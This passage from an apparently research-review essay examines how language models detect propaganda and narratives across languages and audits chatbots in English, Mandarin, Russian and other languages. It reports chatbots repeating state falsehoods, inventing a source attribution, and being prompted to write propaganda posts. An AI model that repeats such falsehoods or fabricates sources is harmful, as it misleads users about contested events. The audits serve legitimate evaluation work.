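| Agreement between annotators | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The systems did far better than random guessing, but they still missed many narratives or added wrong ones. Trained annotators often disagreed, and supervisors had to settle the final labels, so some of the systems' apparent errors may be reasonable readings. Disagreement doesn't explain all the errors, though, because annotators agreed much more in Bulgarian than in the other languages, yet the best system did worse in Bulgarian than in Hindi, Portuguese or Russian.

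English had the lowest top score of the five languages, even though models usually do best in English. The top Hindi score is also odd, because it came from DUTtask10, a team that scored only 0.03 in Russian and Portuguese. The team that won in English, Portuguese and Russian scored 0.32 in Hindi. The Hindi test articles had an average of 1.3 labels each, compared with 4.0 for the Portuguese ones. Many Hindi articles may have fitted none of the narratives, in which case a system could do well by answering "Other" most of the time. The ranking of languages in this test is therefore a poor guide to how well models understand each one.

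Most of the leading systems used language models that the teams had trained or organised for the task. The team that won in three languages trained a Llama 3.2 model on a more balanced version of the data and had it classify articles in several steps, following the levels of the list. The team that came third in English assigned one narrative to each copy of a model and had the copies discuss the article. The competition didn't compare these systems with a standard chatbot given a simple instruction, so it doesn't show how much the teams' methods added.

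In another part of the competition, systems had to classify how an article portrays the people and organisations in it, choosing from 22 roles such as "victim", "peacemaker" and "traitor". The article about Russian culture portrays Russia as a victim and the Munich Philharmonic as a bigot. The best systems got the roles exactly right for 41% of the mentions in English and up to 59% in Portuguese. The winner in English, Portuguese and Russian, which had translated the training articles into English to get more examples, came eighth in Hindi.

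The third part gave systems the main narrative and asked them to explain why it fitted the article. The best scores were between 0.70 and 0.76, but a small model with no special training scored between 0.63 and 0.68. The scores measured how similar each explanation was to one a person had written. They can't reliably identify explanations that misread the cultural context, because those may use much the same words as good ones.

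A correct match does not prove that an article is propaganda, either. One of the climate narratives is "Criticism of climate policies", which would fit many ordinary opinion columns. Piskorski and colleagues also acknowledge that the list covers narratives of interest to media analysts at Western institutions. If a Hindi newspaper repeats a claim about the war that matters mainly in Indian politics, the correct label in this test may well be "Other".

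### Manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram posts

The Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Workshop (UNLP) ran a competition on detecting persuasion techniques, using 9,557 posts from Ukrainian Telegram channels that media experts had labelled by hand. Systems had to name the techniques in each post and mark the manipulative passages. Twenty-two teams took part, and Team GA won both contests, scoring 0.49 for naming techniques and 0.64 for marking passages (UNLP, 2025). The two scores measure different things, so they don't prove that finding a manipulative passage is easier than naming the technique it uses.

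Small classifiers and language models performed similarly here. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) describes an entry that came second in naming techniques with a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the team had trained for the task. To mark passages, the team used XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual classifier. Rahman and Rahman (2025) came third in naming techniques with the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, which did better than the other classifiers they tried.

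In one paper in *Proceedings of the Fourth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Workshop (UNLP 2025)* (2025), an XLM-RoBERTa model reached a macro-F1 of 0.43, while a lightly trained language model scored between 0.28 and 0.33. A language model that could look up reference material scored 0.31, slightly below a simple method based on word counts (0.32 to 0.36). These low scores probably depend on how the team set up its models, since a trained language model came second in the competition. But no method scored far above 0.5, even with thousands of labelled Ukrainian posts for training.

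### Labelling disinformation in eight languages

Newsrooms rarely have thousands of labelled posts, so many would like to use a model with only an instruction. PROMPT, a European project that builds AI tools for studying disinformation, tried this on posts in eight languages. Maria Hul, who worked on it at the company opsci, describes the experiment in *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis* (2025).

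Several models filled in more than 20 fields for each post, including its narrative, persuasion techniques, use of irony and emotional triggers. For example, if a post claimed that a vaccine was rushed and that nobody knows what is in it, a model might list health authorities as the target, "experimental vaccines" as the narrative and fear as the emotion.

Hul reports that the same post sometimes got different labels on different runs, and that models could invent labels or ignore the required format. To catch errors, the team compared the models' majority answer with its own manual checks, particularly in less common languages. The team also planned to use fewer categories, partly in response to journalists' feedback.

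Hul gives no accuracy scores, so the experiment shows that this kind of labelling is practical but not how often it is right. The test posts came from EUvsDisinfo, an EU database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. These posts can show whether models recognise known narratives, but they give little evidence of how often the models would flag ordinary news. A majority vote also can't catch a local allusion that all the models miss.

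### Cow urine as medicine on Indian YouTube

Some misleading texts appeal to both religious and scientific authority. Cows are sacred in Hinduism, and many Hindus regard cow urine, *gomutra*, as purifying. Some Indian YouTubers promote it as a cure for obesity, liver disease or cancer, and a junior health minister endorsed it in 2019 as a basis for cancer drugs. *When Cow Urine Cures Constipation on YouTube* (Khan, Kandala and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 videos about gomutra in English, Hindi and Urdu, of which 24 promoted it and six debunked it.

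Speakers mix the two kinds of authority. One says that gomutra suits people with high cholesterol or a fatty liver because it "reduces phlegm and wind". "Phlegm" and "wind" probably stand for *kapha* and *vata*, two of the three forces that govern the body in Ayurveda, or traditional Indian medicine. Another speaker shows viewers a patent certificate for using cow urine in cancer drugs, as if a patent proved that a treatment worked.

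Khan and colleagues transcribed the videos automatically and had GPT-4 translate the Hindi and Urdu transcripts into English. GPT-4o then picked out traditional expressions, such as *amrit* (the nectar of immortality), and scientific-sounding ones, such as "detoxifies", in each transcript. It found about 4.4 traditional and 3.2 scientific-sounding expressions per 100 words in the promotional videos, compared with about 1.0 and 1.5 in the debunking ones.

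These counts are rough. A Hindi-speaking member of the team marked the expressions in a third of the transcripts, and GPT-4o's F1 against those labels was 59% for traditional expressions and 52% for scientific ones. It missed nearly half of what the annotator had marked, and more than a third of what it marked was wrong. Khan and colleagues consider this good enough for an exploratory study. The result is weak for a task that mainly involves spotting vocabulary, but because the annotator worked alone, there is no measure of how well two people would have agreed.

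Khan and colleagues' main argument is that a model which treats religious language as a sign of misinformation will flag debunkers along with promoters, since a skilled debunker may also use such language to reach an audience that trusts traditional medicine. The worry is reasonable, and models have similar trouble with people who quote hate speech to condemn it. But the study didn't test it, because no model had to decide whether a video was promoting or debunking gomutra. The debunkers also used less than a quarter as many traditional expressions as the promoters, so a crude filter that flagged videos full of sacred vocabulary would probably have classified most of the debunkers correctly. Six debunking videos are too few to establish either conclusion.

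The second experiment tested how much the wording of the prompt matters. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 listed the intensifiers (words that strengthen a claim, such as "completely" and "absolutely") in the transcripts. The prompt was either formal or friendly, and came with or without solved examples. These are the numbers of different intensifiers each model listed.

| | Formal, no examples | Friendly, no examples | Formal, with examples | Friendly, with examples |
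|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 14 | 34 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 45 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 9 |

A friendlier prompt more than doubled the length of Gemini's list and cut GPT-4o mini's by more than two-thirds, which is a serious problem for anyone using such counts as data.

The agreement figures are less convincing. Khan and colleagues report a kappa of −0.43 between the formal and friendly prompts, and conclude that tone led the models to pick systematically different words. But they calculated kappa only over words that a model had listed at least once, which excludes all the words correctly left out under both prompts. Without those words, kappa cannot rise above zero. Suppose the two prompts produce 100 different words in total, with 50 on both lists and 25 unique to each. Observed agreement is 0.50 and chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25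 = 0.625, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or −0.33, even though each list shares two-thirds of its words with the other. The kappas between pairs of models, which ranged from −0.26 to 0.21, have a milder form of the same problem.

Khan and colleagues also found that the men in the videos used words of absolute certainty, such as "never" and "permanent", about eight times as often as the women. They warn that a model looking for exaggerated claims could overlook women who promote gomutra in gentler language. They did not test this risk either. It is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only 33 speakers.

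The study's evidence is too narrow to support its conclusion that prompts alone cannot give models cultural competence. The prompts varied in tone and in the use of examples, but the study didn't test whether background about Ayurveda or Indian politics would help. The models also worked from English translations, so the results don't show how they would have handled the Hindi.

GPT-4o seems to know that cow urine has religious meaning. In one scenario from *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025), a local official responsible for sanitation sees a temple priest spread cow dung on the walls and send for cow urine before a ceremony. GPT-4o and Gemini explained the importance of the ritual, while GPT-4o mini, Llama and Mixtral put people's health first. The researchers counted only the first kind of answer as correct, which is debatable when the person asking is in charge of public health. This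 is only one scenario, but it suggests that GPT-4o's poor scores on the YouTube transcripts were not due to complete ignorance of the tradition.

### Where models do well

A companion study of 100 gomutra videos found more favourable results. In *Dharma, Data and Deception*, Munir, Kandala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to tag 14 persuasion tactics in the translated transcripts, and four people then accepted or rejected the tags. They accepted 96% of the tags for claims that a remedy works, 96% for calls to action and 92% for appeals to tradition or religion. So when a speaker openly invokes tradition, models can usually label it correctly.

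The reviewers judged only the tags the models proposed, so these figures measure precision and do not directly measure recall. Comparing the models gives some idea of what they missed. GPT-5 added about 20 tags per transcript and GPT-4o about three. Reviewers accepted 85% of GPT-5's tags and 90% of GPT-4o's, or roughly 17 accepted tags per transcript against three. GPT-4o must therefore have missed most of the tactics, although its precision was slightly higher. Reviewers may also have been too generous, because it is easier to agree with a plausible label than to think of a better one.

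The models did worst at labeling moral obligation, which had only 24 tags, and rebuttal, where a speaker rejects or dismisses opposing evidence. Reviewers accepted 65% of the tags for each and agreed with each other less than usual on both. Munir and colleagues note that debunkers often use sarcasm and innuendo, which models do not capture consistently. The models found rebuttals almost five times as often in debunking videos as in promotional ones, so debunkers depend more on a tactic that models label badly. Models almost perfectly label the promoters' most common tactic, which is saying that the remedy works.

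## Do a model's answers about propaganda change with the language of the question?

They often do, but asking in the language closest to a government's propaganda does not always produce the worst answers. In July 2026, eleven chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 33% of their answers to ordinary questions in Mandarin and 24% in English, but three of them did worse in English. Among four related open models questioned in Russian, one adapted for Ukrainian gave Russian narratives more credence than one adapted for Russian.

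These tests are about what a model says in its own voice, not whether it can spot a narrative in someone else's article.

### How an audit works

Researchers choose a false or contested claim, translate a question about it into several languages and ask the model each version. They code each answer by whether it debunks the claim, repeats it or hedges. If the translations are faithful and the model answers each version consistently, any difference in the results comes from the language.

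The wording of the question matters as much as its language. For example, one false claim is that eight million people in Taiwan signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. A neutral question asks whether this happened. A leading question assumes that it did and asks for details. A third kind of prompt tells the model to write a post spreading the claim, which tests whether the model will help a propagandist, who isn't being misled. Refusing is a good response to that instruction, but it doesn't tell someone who asked the neutral question whether the claim is true.

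A single average hides these differences. Suppose one chatbot answers neutral and leading questions correctly but writes any falsehood on request, while another refuses all such requests and corrects leading questions but gives false answers to all neutral questions. In a test with equal numbers of each type of prompt, both fail a third of the time, though the second is far more dangerous to ordinary users.

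In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) put 300 queries to chatbots in five languages and found that wording affected how often they cited sources linked to the Russian state. dev.ua's *Almost every fifth response* reports that this happened for about 11% of neutral queries, 18% of biased ones and 24% of malicious ones. These figures count citations, and a chatbot can cite a state outlet to refute it.

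### Chatbots did better than search engines in English

The most encouraging results come from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They took 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. In mid-July, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions. All six chatbots had web access.

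The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of cases. For instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the beginning, analysed the premise or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. It rated an answer "muddled" if it did only some of these, and a complete failure if it did none. Muddled answers count as failures in the three-quarters figure.

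For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Both standards were lenient. One sound link was enough for a page of search results to pass, even if a reader clicked on a different one, and a chatbot could avoid complete failure without debunking the story. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

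Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many "failed" answers included useful context and links. Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft.

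All the questions were in English, and none asked a chatbot to write propaganda. The test also left out stories that are accurate but slanted. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim, which may have given the chatbots something reliable to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when there are many questionable sources and few good ones.

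### The same claims in English and Mandarin

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of 11 chatbots. The audit tested them on ten pro-China falsehoods, five about Taiwan and five about the West, using a neutral, a leading and an instructing prompt for each. The figures below exclude the instructing prompts.

| Share of answers | English | Mandarin |
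|---|---|---|
| Repeating a false claim, all chatbots | 24% | 33% |
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Claims about the West | 15% | 25% |
| Meta AI | 10% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 30% | 50% |
| Using stock phrases of Chinese propaganda | 7% | 18% |

Each chatbot answered 20 of these questions per language. Meta AI was 2.5 times as likely to repeat a falsehood in Mandarin as in English, but that reflects only five answers against two. The overall gap of nine percentage points is more reliable because it reflects roughly 20 answers in 220, but the questions covered only ten claims, so one or two unusual ones could change it a lot. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. It is also unclear which versions NewsGuard tested, because its list includes ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both of which were already in its audit from early 2025.

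When asked neutrally in English about the petition claim, Mistral's Vibe found no credible evidence of the petition. When asked in Mandarin, it cited Xinhua, China's state news agency, and said that millions had signed.

Chatbots did worst on Taiwan, but the gap between English and Mandarin answers there was only five points, compared with ten for the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that the world's media report little of Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media supply much of what a chatbot finds. If so, the English answers were nearly as bad as the Mandarin ones because there is little reliable coverage of Taiwan in English either.

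The last row of the table covers answers that may contain no false statement. Lin and Blachez searched for set phrases such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", which appeared more than twice as often in Mandarin. A fact-checker would miss this repetition, but a phrase count may also include answers that merely quote an official line and attribute it to Beijing.

The audit tested only falsehoods that favoured China, so the results can't show whether asking in Mandarin makes chatbots more pro-China or simply less accurate about everything.

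### When English is the worse language

An earlier NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots in seven languages reported failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. The chatbots did no better in English than in German, and clearly worse than in French.

We can't compare these rates with the 2026 ones to see whether chatbots have improved. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counted both false claims and non-responses as failures, while the 24% and 33% from 2026 count only false claims and exclude the instructing prompts.

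The French newspaper *Les Echos* found an even clearer case of a chatbot doing worse in English. According to Euronews (2025), Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France, President Emmanuel Macron and Brigitte Macron 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. French journalists cover the Macrons closely, and much of that reporting never appears in English. Accuracy seems to depend on how much reliable material exists on the subject in the language of the question, which favours English for Chinese politics and French for French politics.

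### Four related models questioned about Ukraine

Commercial chatbots come with moderation and often with web search. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models without either. One was Google's Gemma 3 12B, and the other three were adaptations of it: Lapa for Ukrainian, Saiga for Russian, and MamayLM, which the Bulgarian institute INSAIT developed for use in Ukraine.

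The test covered ten disputes about the war and Ukrainian history. For each dispute, the researchers gave the model two opposing positions, one internationally recognised and one matching a Russian narrative, and asked it to divide 100% between them. In the long version of the prompt, they asked the model to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments first; in the short version, they asked for a quick summary. They used both versions in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

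With the long prompt in Russian, Lapa gave the recognised position only 50.5% on average, against 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga, although one would expect Lapa to resist the Russian narratives best. The biggest gap came on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, where Lapa gave the recognised position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed much the same facts, but Saiga called the claim propaganda, while Lapa treated it as one side of a scholarly debate.

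Kamińska and Klynina call this a fine-tuning paradox, but MamayLM, which was also meant for Ukraine, did almost exactly as well as the Russian-oriented model on the long Russian prompts. So adapting a model to Ukrainian need not cause this weakness, which may come from how Lapa's developers trained it. The suggestion that Lapa fell back on what Gemma had learned from Russian text also fits the results poorly, because Lapa should then have scored close to Gemma's 70%.

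The evidence that the language of the question matters is weaker than it looks. Kamińska and Klynina report each model's score as its distance from the average of all four models. With the long prompt, Lapa was 9.5 points below the average in English, 12 below in Ukrainian and 18.5 below in Russian. Saiga was 5.5, 7 and 9 points above the average in the same languages, which the researchers interpret as a sign that Saiga resists disinformation better in Russian. However, the four distances always add up to zero, so a drop in one model's score makes the others look better. If Lapa's own score dropped by 12 points between English and Russian and the other models' scores stayed the same, Lapa would move nine points further below the average and each of the others would appear to gain three. That would account for nearly all of Saiga's 3.5-point rise.

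Some answers also changed with the length of the prompt. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians and Russians are separate nations, Gemma assigned 75% to the recognised position with the short prompt and 35% with the long one. With the long prompt, it had just written that the evidence for that position was significantly stronger, so its written answer would have given a reader a quite different impression from the percentage.

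Answers on some topics were more stable. With the long prompt in Russian, all four models gave the recognised position on Crimea exactly 75%, and Lapa never went below 60% on the killings in Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this stability to the large amount of legal and forensic documentation, which is plausible. However, the models share a base and two of them produced identical text, so their matching results on Crimea are not independent.

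### Political opinions in five Pakistani languages

Language can also change a model's answers when there is no false claim to debunk. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) adapted the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Native speakers checked translations into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Thirteen models generated a response to each statement, and a classifier converted each response into a degree of agreement.

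Most models came out left-wing and libertarian. GPT models were left-libertarian in English but moved towards the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages, while Claude stayed libertarian. The paper is less consistent about individual languages. It describes Sindhi answers as consistently libertarian and left-wing in one passage, but as shifting towards the authoritarian right in another.

Part of the shift could come from the measurement. A classifier that misreads Balochi or religious language would change a model's measured position even if the model's answers expressed the same opinions as in English. The paper opens with an Urdu answer about the death penalty whose traditional religious wording looks like support for violence when taken out of its cultural context. Nadeem and colleagues also acknowledge that the test comes from Western political thought and may not fit Islamic jurisprudence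 or tribal governance.

In a second experiment, four models wrote headlines for and against 11 contested issues, such as blasphemy laws and the rights of religious minorities. GPT-3.5 then sorted the headlines by frame. On minority rights, Claude emphasised universal fairness, while GPT-4 combined fairness with morality and regulation. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on morality, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek on policy. Because the prompts asked for both sides of every issue, these results show which arguments a model tends to use but are weak evidence of which side it favours.

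### Following state media into the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, that a model may favour a government more in that government's language because state-controlled media get into the text from which models learn. They support this with six studies, mostly about China.

They first looked for state text in CulturaX, an open training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents. For comparison, they had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%,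 depending on the keyword. (Lin and Blachez cite the study as finding almost a quarter for such content in general, but that is the top of the range.)

Waight and colleagues point out that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1. That ratio compares text copied across the web with pages from one site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still high. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would remove little of the material.

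Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the text was in the models' training data, but not that it affected their answers.

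The third study tested for such an effect by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web text. All of them then received the same training in following English instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers about China with those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

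After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the articles had no effect. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so, which means some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general and some from the scripts specifically. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

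This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training data and observes the result, so the causal argument depends heavily on it. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the last text a model is trained on influences it most, and here that was the state text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism.

If commercial models work the same way, they should praise China more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both languages. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers after they had been translated into the same language, so they didn't know which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the Chinese answers were not just more positive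 overall. When a model judged the answers, Claude Opus and GPT-4o showed a larger difference between the languages than the smaller Claude Sonnet and GPT-3.5. A fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party.

The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable to those in power the models' answers tended to be in that country's language. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Neither Russia nor Iran is among the 37. The models in the paper are now out of date, but the same team reports in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, that the pattern holds for GPT-5.5. The team found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models.

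### Training data, search results or safety training?

State media make up a much larger share of the available text in some smaller languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched web data used for training models and found that state media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is lower than Waight's because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere. "State media" here also includes independent public broadcasters, which account for nearly all of the 7% in Hausa. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic, reasoning that the web will mostly reflect the state's views where Russian law suppresses others.

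A chatbot with web access can also pick up a state's version of events while answering. In NewsGuard's audit, the Chinese sites of the Russian outlet Sputnik appeared nine times in Mandarin answers, while no English answer cited any Sputnik site. NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones.

Li and colleagues tested this route directly by asking four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and varying the documents the models received. When the documents were state media from the country whose language the question was in, answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with the state's English-language articles, which are written for foreigners. Supplying media from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages but made the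 English answers agree less with Wikipedia. Li and colleagues treat agreement with Wikipedia as a measure of factuality, which is convenient but debatable for contested borders.

For recent false stories, search results in the language of the question are a likelier cause of a gap between languages than training data. NPR's narratives were at most eight months old, so the chatbots probably relied on search for much of their information about them. For general judgements about a government, the evidence for training data is stronger, because Llama 2's answer about autocracy changed with the language even though the model had no access to the web.

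Uneven safety training is harder to assess. If developers teach a model to reject false premises and refuse propaganda mainly in English, it should do worse in other languages whatever the topic. In NewsGuard's audit, Inflection's chatbot refused when told in English to write a post about an invented diplomatic snub, but in Mandarin it recited Beijing's position on Taiwan. This fits the explanation, but the Mandarin answer could equally reflect Chinese training text. Uneven safety training also doesn't explain why Mistral's chatbot did worse on the Macrons in English.

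Developers can also build in a political line. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer, while ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time. Such controls can work in every language. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a developer's home region affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation all at once, which makes the causes hard to separate from outside.

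An audit could better separate these explanations by asking the same questions with web search on and off, and by including falsehoods unrelated to the government concerned. If the gap between languages disappeared without search, that would suggest the retrieved sources were causing it. If the gap also appeared for unrelated falsehoods, that would suggest weaker safety training or a weaker command of the language.

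## How do regional experts find what models miss?

A regional expert has native command of a region's language and professional knowledge of its politics, media or culture. Regional experts find many of these failures by reading the reasons a model gives, because a model can label an article correctly for a reason that no local reader would accept. They also write questions that models tend to get wrong, and some try to provoke offensive answers.

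The most detailed plan for reviewing the reasons models give is Kianimoghadam Jouneghani's March 2026 proposal. It builds on InDor, the corpus of news in English, Farsi, Italian and Russian. The proposal reports no results, and its abstract still described the study as ongoing when Kianimoghadam Jouneghani presented it at the Information Disorder Workshop that May.

### How readers built the InDor corpus

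Gemelli and colleagues wanted a dataset that reflected how readers see the news, which they say most earlier datasets did not. Their contributors collected articles, labelled them and helped to evaluate language models on the same task. *Citizen-Dataset for fighting misinformation online*, by team member Stranisci, describes the Citizen-Dataset Lab, which shares its name with InDor's online repository. There, members of the public gather news they consider untrustworthy, annotate it and discuss what software would help them search for information.

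The finished corpus has 4,155 annotated news items. Annotators graded how problematic each item was, marked the passages responsible and wrote a rationale, often in an "if … then …" form that prompts them to explain how a passage affects a reader. One annotator's rationale, "Slam is emotive language", identifies a word without explaining its effect. Another annotator wrote that if an article stresses how little coverage a navy plane crash received, it implies that the media or the government played the crash down.

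Both rationales come from the *information disorder sample*, a small file on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. The file has no description, but its labels match InDor's, so it probably comes from the same project. Its grades are "none", "slightly", "moderately" and "highly".

Some labels show how a careful reader can go wrong without local knowledge. An annotator writing in Italian gave the top grade to a report that the Philippine drug regulator had suspended sales of Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine, reasoning that mentioning serious side effects, even hypothetical ones, may put people off vaccination. But the suspension was real. In late 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, had warned that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had never had the disease, and hundreds of thousands of Filipino schoolchildren had already received it. A health reporter in Manila would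 have known the report was true because it was the main story of the week.

The same annotator labelled an item in Spanish about a Colombian football club whose new sponsor is the league itself. The deal includes vouchers for matches with a particular referee and passes to the referees' dressing rooms. This is plainly satire about biased refereeing, but the annotator marked a joke about introducing a girlfriend to one's parents, saying it objectified women. The marked passage is in Italian, so the annotator probably read a translation.

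A third item complains that American media misrepresent events in Ukraine as a "Russian invasion". The annotator marked that phrase as feeding stereotypes about a nation, even though the writer was objecting to it. The annotator did not mark the writer's own loaded phrase, "post-coup regime".

These few odd labels come from a small file and don't show how common such mistakes are. The annotators also had little text to judge from, since each item is a headline and at most three sentences, not always in their original order. Still, all three rationales would count as culturally misaligned if a model had written them.

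### Do uneven scores show a cultural blind spot?

The InDor team tested two models, Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick and Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. Gemelli and colleagues conclude that current models fail to capture how manipulated news differs between cultures. Summarising the results behind this conclusion, Kianimoghadam Jouneghani reports that adding solved examples to the prompt helped the models mark passages in Farsi and Russian, but made their choices on English news less like those of non-native readers. The team measured this with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two passages, so a model could get credit for marking a different sentence with a similar meaning.

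LLaMA 4's judgements also matched some groups of annotators better than others. Its alignment score was 0.44 with men and 0.37 with women. On English news, it was 0.47 with Farsi speakers and 0.36 with Italian speakers.

Kianimoghadam Jouneghani attributes these gaps to models failing to reason across cultures, but the gap between the two language groups doesn't fit this explanation well. Both groups were reading English news as outsiders, and a model with a Western outlook should, if anything, agree more with the Italian speakers. The gap between men and women isn't obviously about national culture either.

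Ordinary disagreement can produce gaps of this size. Suppose a model matches the majority view in two groups equally often, on 80% of articles. Members of one group depart from their own majority 10% of the time, and members of the other 30% of the time. If there are only two labels and the errors are independent, the model will agree with individuals in the two groups at these rates:

- Consistent group: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%
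- Divided group: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

The 12-point gap comes entirely from how much the members of each group disagree among themselves. The model understands both groups equally well.

According to Kianimoghadam Jouneghani, InDor's annotators had consistently low agreement on which passages to mark, partly because two people can object to the same insinuation and mark different sentences. Agreement is easier to reach on whole texts. Lutskiv and Yatsyshyn's *Classifying multilingual information streams* reports a kappa of 0.85 for sorting 1,066 texts in Ukrainian, Russian and English into news, analysis, propaganda and noise. Low agreement on passages therefore doesn't prove that InDor's annotators also disagreed about severity, but in the public sample they sometimes did. One annotator saw no problem with an article defending Ivanka Trump against a charge of plagiarism, and another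 graded it "slightly" problematic.

So the group scores alone are weak evidence of cultural misreading. A better test would have Iranians and outsiders label the same Farsi articles, then consider only the articles the Iranians agree on. If the model's labels for those articles matched the outsiders' rather than the Iranians', it would be misreading the culture. There is stronger evidence that models fall short on Maggini and colleagues' immigration headlines, because native speakers usually agreed with each other much more than with the models.

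### Reviewing a model's reasons

In Kianimoghadam Jouneghani's procedure, the model first assigns a news item a severity grade, marks a passage and gives a rationale. Experts then check the facts and use a rubric to assess whether the model identified implicit geopolitical framing, local idioms and tropes that depend on the region's history. They rewrite any culturally misaligned rationale, such as one that misses a metaphor's mocking tone, and correct the grade where necessary.

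The procedure for settling disagreements has four steps:

1. Experts review the item independently.
2. If they disagree, they discuss it under the shared rubric.
3. If they still disagree, a third expert decides.
4. If the case remains unresolved, it stays out of the bank of examples that later prompts draw on.

Reviewing articles independently keeps experts from adopting the opinion of whoever speaks first. Leaving out unresolved cases keeps contradictory advice away from the model, but it also removes the articles that informed local readers disagree about. In a polarised country, these probably include many of the most politically important articles. A model given only cases the experts agreed on may then be too confident about the rest.

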